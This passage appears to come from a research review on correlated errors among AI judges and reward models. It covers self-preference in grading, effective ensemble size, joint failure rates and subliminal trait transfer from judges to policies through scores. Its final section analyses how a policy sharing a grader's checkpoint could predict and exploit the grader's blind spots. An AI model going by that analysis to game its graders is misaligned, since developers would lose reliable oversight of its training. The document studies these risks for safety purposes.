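Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities. The baseline $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that they would agree if they had the same accuracies but were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two fully confident models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65%, of the questions.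 If these two agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. The researchers didn't establish its cause.

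Newer models still make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Errors were therefore substantially correlated even across families, and only slightly more so within a family.

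### Judges favor models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects grading by having nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no reference solutions. The researchers measured similarity separately, by comparing each judge's answers with each model's on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, since capable models both resemble capable judges and deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice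 questions (51% versus 41%).

A judge can favor a similar model without recognizing its style. Kim and colleagues show this by treating the judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. The amount by which this inflates a model's accuracy is

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{judge wrong, model right}).$$

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a model gets 60 right. If their errors were independent, they would both miss eight questions and give the same wrong answer to about three of them. The judge would accept those three wrong answers and reject 12 correct ones, so the model's measured accuracy would be about 51%. Now suppose the model misses 15 of the 20 questions the judge misses, and gives the same wrong answer to nine. The judge accepts those nine and rejects only five correct answers, so measured accuracy rises to 64%. In the real data, judges overrated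 most models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

Familiar wording also seems to influence judges. *Who Judges Matters* studied panels that chose between pairs of responses and found that judges from all four families tested favored responses from their own family. Much of this preference was related to the probability the judge assigned to the text.

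None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's marks. Goel and colleagues did train models in a related setup, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a larger "student" learns from labels produced by a smaller "supervisor" and can end up more accurate than it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

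On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, the supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, and training on the supervisors' labels raised the students by 7.4 points. Goel and colleagues also trained each student separately on the true labels. Of the questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the version trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% correctly. They attribute this to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked, though some of it could be chance variation between the two training runs. The students were trained to imitate labels, not to maximize a score, so the experiment supports the value of a dissimilar grader only by analogy.

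### What correlated errors cost an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps when graders share part of their error. Put all the graders on one scale and write grader $j$'s error on a response as $e_j = c + u_j$. The common part $c$ is the same for every grader, while the individual parts $u_j$ are independent. If each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two graders have correlation $\rho$, then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging over $J$ graders divides the individual variance by $J$ but leaves the common variance as it was:

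$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

For independent graders, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The ensemble is therefore worth as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. However many graders a developer adds, this effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Afrin and Shihab then consider best-of-n sampling, choosing among $K$ responses. They prove that the ensemble's score for the chosen response exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. This leaves out any error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, since such an error doesn't affect which one is chosen. The table applies the formulas to five graders with $\sigma = 1$ and 64 responses.

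| Graders | Effective number | Variance of average error | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, $\rho = 0$ | 5 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.2$ | 2.8 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.8$ | 1.2 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| One | 1 | 1.00 | 2.9 |

At a correlation of 0.8, five graders lower the bound by only 8% compared with one, and an unlimited number would lower it by only about 11%.

The bound assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Strictly, $v$ must be large enough to cover the tails of the error distribution, and it equals the variance when the errors are normal. The bound could fail for a grader that occasionally gives nonsense an enormous score, even if the grader's error variance were small.

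The overstatement is usually smaller than the bound, because a response usually wins partly on its real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy changes in response to the scores and can move toward responses where the graders' errors are larger or more alike.

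### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

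The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using a standard statistical method for combining labels closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

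Judges from different families still made correlated mistakes. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs, but the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Seven judges, the best from each family, were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. The gap between same-family and other pairs was larger, at 0.11, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, as they might when training a policy. However, the panel contained only two same-family pairs, so both estimates of the gap are imprecise.

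Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

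*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Unlike most of Kohli's panels, this one clearly beat each of its members. Adding a second family helped more than adding a second prompt for the same family.

Using a different kind of judge may not make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with two specialized decision models, and the two kinds made correlated errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the human labels, similar training and reluctance to award top marks, but the data couldn't distinguish between them.

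*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. A high correlation isn't necessarily evidence of a shared flaw, because every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Hard questions create a similar problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will appear to agree too much if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Correcting for this requires a measure of difficulty, and different measures lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among the human labelers, and it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) estimated difficulty from the models' own errors on a task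 about inferring a teammate's thoughts. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independent models would have been. Based on difficulty alone, they would be expected to all be wrong 3.8 to 11.2 times as often.

This second method can hide the problem it is meant to measure. If every model has the same false belief, questions about it will count as hard because the models get them wrong. On questions without a hint, for example, most of the copies chose the option listed first. The cause makes little difference to a developer's immediate risk, because the graders fail together either way, but it affects the remedy. More varied graders could correct a shared habit but might not help with questions that are too hard for all of them.

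Using different models still has some value. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model. The mixed group had less correlated errors (0.42 versus 0.80) and was 2.7 points more accurate on average. When the models differed in accuracy, majority votes usually did worse than the best member. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by a mixture of models also failed together less often than repeated samples from one model, but no mixture beat the best single model.

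### When every model fails at once

You can't tell from an average correlation how often all the models are wrong together, a rate Chen calls $\beta$. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three miss the first question, and a different model misses each of the other three. Each model is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong on one question in four, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence. If instead a different pair misses each of the first three questions and no model misses the fourth, every pairwise correlation is still zero, but the three models are never all wrong together.

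Chen also describes how a few universally difficult questions put a floor under $\beta$. If all models fail together on a share $\pi$ of questions and otherwise err independently at a rate $\alpha_0$, then $m$ models are all wrong at a rate of

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m.$$

With $\pi = 5\%$ and $\alpha_0 = 20\%$, three models all fail on 5.8% of questions. Adding more models lowers this toward 5% but never below it.

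To measure $\beta$, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of these failures may also come from the scoring, since a wrong answer key or a program that misreads correct answers would make every model appear to fail.

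When graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice answers, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Guessing from a list gives each model some chance of being right, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it would be in open-ended work.

Chen's models answered questions rather than grading responses, but the same mathematics applies to graders. A policy gains most reliably from responses that every grader overrates, and a low average correlation doesn't guarantee that such responses are rare.

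### Measuring the common error

Disagreement among graders reflects only their individual errors. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the expected variance among $J$ graders' scores for a response is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2.$$

Five graders with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$ have the same expected disagreement, 0.16, as five independent graders with $\sigma^2 = 0.2$. But the variance of the average error is 0.84 for the correlated graders and 0.04 for the independent ones.

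Telling the two ensembles apart requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure can look like an error the graders share. Suppose five graders have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the developer compares their scores with human ratings whose noise also has a variance of 1. Subtracting the human rating from each score puts the same noise into all five apparent errors. Each apparent error then has a variance of 2 and each pair has a covariance of 1, so the errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The developer would wrongly conclude that the five graders are worth 1.7 independent ones.

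Quirks in the human ratings may have inflated some of the published correlations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65, but any quirk in the human rating would have affected both models' differences. Kohli acknowledges that the most common human label isn't necessarily correct on items people disagree about.

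With a second, independent measure, the developer can calculate each grader's errors against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of errors, which averages out the noise. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, one noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.626, and two gave 0.623. Independent measures are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, and the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

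In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, four models from three families were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure probably understates their independence, because errors were measured against a single held-out reward model. Choosing the best of 32 responses with all four graders instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality by about a third for one policy and almost half for another, but quality itself improved much less.

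Another audit used mathematics problems with known answers, so it didn't need a learned measure of quality. Five reward models chose among 32 solutions from a small language model that solved only 3% of the problems it attempted. Averaging all five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one model, and no other way of combining the scores clearly did better. The average picked a correct solution for 10% of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. The size of these effects may not carry over to larger models, because the audit tested one weak policy on a single task.

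These audits selected among finished responses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) instead used judges' verdicts as the reward in training. When a judge had some doubt about a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse questions with that kind of answer, even when it knew the answer. Replacing the judge with a jury didn't remove the effect, because the jurors had the same doubt.

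## Can a grader's hidden traits reach a policy through scores alone?

The judges in that last experiment passed on doubts about the answers they were grading. A judge can also have traits unrelated to what it grades, such as a fondness for one animal. Researchers have known since 2025 that a model can pick up such a trait by training on another model's unrelated text. Two papers from 2026 test whether a judge's preferences among responses can pass on such a trait when the policy writes all the text itself. One also compares judges built from the policy's own checkpoint with judges built on other models, which the work on ensembles does not do.

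### Traits in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the original effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. It occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

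Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared start. It assumes that teacher and student begin with identical weights, that the teacher then takes one small gradient step on some objective, and that the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs. The inputs can be anything. Write $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_S$ for the two changes in weights, $\eta$ for the student's learning rate, and $J$ for the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student minimizes squared error, its step is about $\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$, so

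$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\approx\; \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for those inputs. Since the teacher's step improved its performance on its objective, a small overlapping step by the student also improves the student's performance on that objective, even if the student isn't trained on it. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for other reasons, so the steps may not overlap.

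The guarantee covers only a first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to a full training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student matched only outputs unrelated to the digit classes, yet it learned to classify digits. Its updates stayed weakly aligned with the digit task throughout training. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same effect from the hidden layers that feed both kinds of output and show that having fewer unrelated outputs limits how much of the skill can pass through them.

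Language models seem to transmit the trait as a direction in their internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. The vector's effect on unrelated text is specific to the model. Adding a trait's vector to an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

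*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and the student's weights made the effect stronger, which supports the idea that the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears in a Qwen student if the system prompt differs between training and testing.

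In all these experiments, the student imitates something the teacher produced. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that writes its own responses and receives only a judgment of each one.

### One bit per comparison

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) let a judge influence a student only by choosing between the student's responses. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no special prompt, wrote five number sequences for each request. The judge then calculated each sequence's probability under a prompt saying it loved a particular animal and under a neutral prompt. The sequence whose log-probability rose most under the animal prompt, relative to the neutral one, was labeled preferred, and the one whose log-probability rose least was labeled rejected.

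The researchers trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or by ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sequences. They trained a second version with the labels swapped and a control version on pairs chosen with the neutral prompt alone. They then asked each version to choose its favorite of five animals and measured the log-probabilities of the answers.

For cats, DPO raised the preference by 5.47 relative to the control on the paper's measure, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.87. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it much less, by +0.90 and −0.32. For comparison, the original method, which trains students on a cat-loving teacher's own numbers, raised it by 6.52. For lions, DPO on the labels raised the preference by 9.51, compared with 1.40 for training on the teacher's numbers. The effect was weakest for pandas. A second round of labeling and training sometimes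 strengthened the preference.

The comparison between normal and swapped labels is the most convincing evidence. With DPO, both versions trained on the same pairs of sequences, so only the label direction can explain why one moved up and the other down. The control is harder to interpret because its labels favored sequences to which the neutral judge assigned high probability, which is itself a kind of training signal.

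The design also makes transfer easier than in normal training. Subtracting the neutral score isolates the animal's influence, which a developer would normally have no reason to do. Picking the two extremes out of five then amplifies that influence. The main experiment needs access to the judge's probabilities, and the researchers describe their tests of judges that write out a choice as preliminary. They did not test a judge from another model family.

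### Lists of invented words, scored by an animal lover

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the subtraction of a neutral judge's scores and used GRPO, which compares each response's score with the others in its group. In their setup, the subtraction would have removed 96 to 99.6% of the trait-carrying judge's effect, so the trait had to reach the policy as a small part of a much larger signal.

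The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimals, and the lists could not include the names of the animals being tested. The judge was the policy's own base model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 examples. A prompted judge therefore had the policy's exact starting weights, while a fine-tuned judge started from the same checkpoint. Policy training ran for 80 steps with groups of eight lists and a KL penalty.

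The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. Kim and Choi call this GRPO with a language-model judge, but most AI judges give a verdict on quality, and a reward model gives a number from its scalar head. A log-probability reflects every small change that the word "elephant" in the prompt makes to the judge's predictions. It's unclear how much these changes would affect a verdict or a reward model's score.

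Because GRPO changes a policy's preferences for many reasons, the researchers trained the policies in pairs. Both members of a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one had a judge that preferred animal $T$ and the other had a judge that preferred animal $E$. The preference margin $B$ is the average log-probability of the name $T$ minus that of $E$, over 40 test items. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

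$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E\big).$$

For example, one set of Llama policies wrote numbers that were scored by judges that preferred either sloths or lemurs. The policies' margin for sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 on average under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Because it fell less under the sloth judge, $S$ was positive, at +0.09. Someone who looked only at the sloth judge's runs would have concluded that this judge pushed policies away from sloths.

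Two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations. Kim and Choi excluded two because too few of the policy's initial lists followed the rules. They tested each of the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of runs and found transfer in 18 at their main criterion, a 10% false-discovery rate, which means that about 10% of such findings should be false alarms. Seventeen of the 18 also met a 5% rate, and the other narrowly missed it. In all 18, the policy moved in the judge's direction. Six of them used lists containing only numbers, which leave no room for hidden spelling.

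The cells share policies and test questions, so their results aren't independent. Under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence, ten cells remain. In another check, the researchers found that one Qwen policy wrote words that suggest slugs, such as "squishy" and "gooey", while a judge that preferred slugs was scoring it. Without that cell, the other 17 still met the main criterion.

The shifts are small. $S$ averages 0.035 over the 18 cells, which means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07, between the two runs.

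### From a score to a preference

Kim and Choi explain the transfer by working out what one update does. If $A(c)$ is the advantage that GRPO gives to list $c$, the margin changes by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_c A(c)\,k(c).$$

Here $k(c)$ measures how the margin changes when training makes list $c$ more likely. It is the dot product of the gradients of the margin and the list's log-probability. A list unrelated in meaning to either animal can still have a large $k(c)$, because the same weights affect both the margin and the list's probability.

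At the first step, the two runs in a pair sample from the same policy and so have the same $k$. The expected difference between them depends on $d(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_T(c) - A_E(c)\big)$, half the difference between the advantages under the two judges:

$$S_1 \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c) = \eta N\,\operatorname{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k,$$

where $N$ is the number of lists and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are standard deviations. The trait reaches the policy only if $d$ and $k$ vary together.

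Whether a policy picks up the judge's trait depends on the policy as well as the scores. Suppose the values of $d$ for four lists are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If $k$ is 3, 1, −1 and −3 for one policy, the sum is 1.4 and that policy's preference moves toward the judge's. If $k$ is 3, −3, −3 and 3 for another policy, the sum is zero and that policy doesn't pick up the trait, even though the trait is equally visible in the scores.

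The formula leads to four stages, each of which can fail while the ones before it succeed.

**Emission** means that the trait shows up in the judge's scores. Kim and Choi tested this by comparing judges that preferred different animals with judges that preferred the same animal but had different wordings or fine-tuning seeds. In 45 of the 46 cells, changing the animal altered the scores more than changing the wording or seed did. Judges tended to favor invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. When judges scored numbers, each animal shifted their preference toward larger or smaller values, but the shift was unrelated to the animal's real size.

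Much of the signal seems to come from the animal's name in the judge's prompt or training data, rather than from the judge's preference for the animal. When the researchers changed the prompt from "You love" to "You hate" the animal, most of the bias in number size remained, and transfer still occurred in three of six cells, compared with five for the original wording. In another test, they fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals, so that only the preference differed. These judges preferred the right animal on new questions, but the policies they trained did not move toward it.

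**Absorption**, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ before training, varied from about −0.47 to +0.42 across cells. In the 35 cells where the researchers could average over eight versions of each judge, absorption correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer, which makes it informative but far from decisive. The cell with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer, and a classifier based on absorption did slightly worse than always guessing "no" at predicting which cells would show transfer.

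**Transfer** is the buildup of these small pushes over 80 steps. The policy's lists and gradients change as it trains, so the initial correlation can weaken or reverse. Results also varied greatly between random seeds, so a single pair of runs is very weak evidence about a cell.

**Behavior** is a change in the answers the policy gives. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells. In two of them, the policy chose the judge's animal more often, by less than one percentage point, but neither increase remained statistically significant after correction for testing twelve cells. In a third, the policy chose the judge's animal slightly less often, even though the margin had moved toward it. A change in the margin can affect "sloths" or lowercase "sloth" without affecting "Sloth", the form that usually starts an answer.

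The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. These judges again scored only meaningless lists. After 80 steps, six of twelve cells showed a reliable shift, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The clearest case was a Qwen policy that began describing itself as harsher. The choices implied by the policies' probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point. The results are therefore evidence that scores alone can pass on unwelcome traits, but much weaker evidence that this would noticeably change a deployed model.

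### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' different scores caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split the reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$, and then trained on

$$r = c + \alpha s.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the part that differs between the judges and keeps everything else.

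They ran this test in two cells with sloth and lemur judges. With $\alpha = 0$, $S$ fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, and neither lower value differed significantly from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting point as before and followed the list rules as often.

The result rules out some mundane explanations, such as a flaw in how the researchers measured preferences. But with $\alpha = 0$, both runs in a pair have the same reward, so they should not differ systematically. Doubling the difference is a more demanding test, but its results were unclear, as $S$ rose to 0.118 in the first cell and fell to 0.045 in the second, and neither change was significant.

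In a further test, transfer stayed about the same when each group's scores were replaced with fixed values that kept only their order. The judge can therefore pass on its trait just by ranking the lists.

The shared part of the reward, which is the average score from judges built on the policy's own model, correlated almost perfectly with the policy's own log-probabilities (0.98 for fine-tuned judges and 1.00 for prompted ones). Training on this average made the policy concentrate on its most likely outputs, much as the earlier calculation for a grader that favors familiar text predicts. $S$ doesn't capture this effect. It measures a trait that someone planted in the judge, so it can't reveal a bias that the judge and policy both inherited from their checkpoint.

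### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi then kept the policy, lists, animals and training recipe the same and changed the judge's underlying model. Qwen judges of similar size scored the Llama policy in every cell, and Llama judges scored the Qwen policy. In eight cells that had shown transfer, they also trained with 8-billion-parameter judges from both families.

| Judge built on | Average emission | Correlation with the own-model judge's trait signal | Cells with transfer |
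|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own model | 0.12 to 0.37 | 1 (by definition) | 18 of 46 |
| The other family, similar size | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 of 46 |
| The policy's family, 8B | 0.10 to 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| The other family, 8B | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |

The ranges cover the averages for each policy and each way of giving the judge its trait. All the judges expressed their preferences about equally strongly, but they favored different lists. Even an 8B judge from the policy's own family had a trait signal almost unrelated to that of the policy's own judge.

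The gradients help explain this. A judge's trait signal tends to favor lists with a high $k$ for the judge's own model. Those lists also move the policy when it is the same model as the judge, but when the two models differ, their values of $k$ for the same lists correlate at only about 0.04. The main exception is the spelling of the animals' names. Every judge favored invented words that shared letters with its animal's name, which gave judges from both families a little in common, but numbers offered no such cue.

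The zeros in the table make the contrast look sharper than it is, because the comparisons between judges used eight pairs of runs, whereas every cell with established transfer in the main experiment had at least 16. The pooled averages are more informative. Weighted by precision, average transfer was 0.016 with the policy's own model as judge and 0.002 with the other family (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005). On matched runs, transfer was 0.010 higher with the same model as judge (interval 0.006 to 0.014). With all cells weighted equally, the difference was similar, but its interval just included zero.

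This is direct evidence that the relation between policy and grader can matter, at least for this reward. It doesn't isolate the effect of the shared checkpoint, because the other judges also differed from the policy in architecture or size, and those from the other family differed in pretraining data and tokenizer too. A cleaner comparison would use judges with the same architecture and pretraining text as the policy but a different pretraining seed.

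### Imitation crosses between models more easily

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used such models to study imitation. Their small Pythia and OLMo models differ in their random starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in the data themselves. The paper uses "initialization" to mean the random weights before pretraining, and its "same model" condition corresponds to what this reference calls a shared checkpoint.

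In the first set of experiments, teachers with a favorite animal generated numbers, and students were trained on those numbers. Tang and colleagues counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, then measured how much those students' preferences had shifted. The data column means data order for Pythia and the pretraining corpus for OLMo.

| Same starting weights? | Same data? | Pythia: above all controls | Pythia: median shift | OLMo: above all controls | OLMo: median shift |
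|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Yes | No | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| No | Yes | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| No | No | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every condition, including between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer therefore does not require a shared checkpoint, contrary to what the theorem and the early failures between models had suggested, but sharing one made transfer much stronger. The medians leave out students that did not beat every control, so they overstate transfer in conditions where few did. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

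In a second set of experiments, more like reinforcement learning, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers from the student's own model. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transmitted more than the same-model teacher.

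Kim and Choi's results seem to conflict with this, but their teacher provides far more information than a score. At each position, it gives probabilities for about 50,000 tokens, including the name of the animal, so a student can learn that "bear" has become more likely even if the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it between a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student. A single score for a list of numbers has no separate entry for "bear", so it can't transfer the trait between models in this way.

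The number-copying results are also compatible with Kim and Choi's. In OLMo, the median shift was about four times as large for the same model as for models that shared neither starting weights nor data. If transfer through scores weakened by the same factor, Kim and Choi's average of 0.016 would fall to about 0.004, which is within their interval for judges from the other family. Their experiment therefore can't rule out weak transfer between unrelated models, and Tang and colleagues' evidence suggests that some is likely.

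Tang and colleagues also found that some checkpoints transmitted traits well but acquired them poorly, while others did the reverse. A failure between two models might therefore come from a teacher that transmits poorly or a student that acquires poorly. This is less likely to explain Kim and Choi's result, because Llama and Qwen each transmitted and acquired traits when paired with themselves.

### Why this is not anticipation

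Kim and Choi's results don't require the policy to represent a flaw or the grader's failure to catch it, and anticipation would require both. The policy never sees the judge's prompt, and a list of made-up words has no flaw to hide. Training makes high-scoring lists more likely, and the weights that produce those lists also happen to affect the probabilities of animal names. The update is computed from the scores and the policy's gradients, using the same formula whether or not the policy knows who is grading it.

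The digit classifier is a simpler example of the same point. It learned a skill from unrelated outputs even though it could not represent a teacher's intentions. The two cells in which policies moved away from a judge's preferred manner also fit the gradient explanation better, since a policy that understood the judge's preference and tried to satisfy it would have had no reason to move away from it.

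The shared checkpoint matters here because the same change in training has similar side effects in the policy and the grader. Separately, it might help the policy predict its grader.

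## Can a policy foresee its own grader's mistakes?

A policy can knowingly exploit a grader's mistake only if the policy represents a flaw in its own response and the grader fails to penalize that flaw. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four cases.

| | Grader penalizes the flaw | Grader misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy represents the flaw** | The policy could avoid the flaw, and training discourages it | The policy can exploit the flaw knowingly, if it also predicts the miss |
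| **Policy doesn't represent the flaw** | Training makes such responses rarer anyway | A correlated blind spot, which training may reinforce by accident |

Suppose a policy summarizes a contract and gives the notice period as 60 days when it is actually 90. The top-right case applies if the policy's activations encode the mismatch and the grader would still give the summary full marks. The policy foresees the grader's mistake only if it also predicts the full marks, rather than getting them by luck.

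### What a shared start removes and what it supplies

When training begins, a policy and a grader from the same checkpoint have nearly the same knowledge. If the policy can detect that an answer gives the wrong notice period, the grader probably can too. Starting from the same checkpoint should therefore leave fewer flaws that the policy detects and the grader misses.

A shared starting checkpoint gives the policy a way to guess which errors its grader will miss. If an error doesn't stand out to the policy on a quick reading, it probably won't stand out to a grader with similar weights. The policy's first judgment of an answer is thus an estimate of the grader's judgment. If the grader favors text to which its base model assigns high probability, the policy's own probabilities can also help predict the grader's scores.

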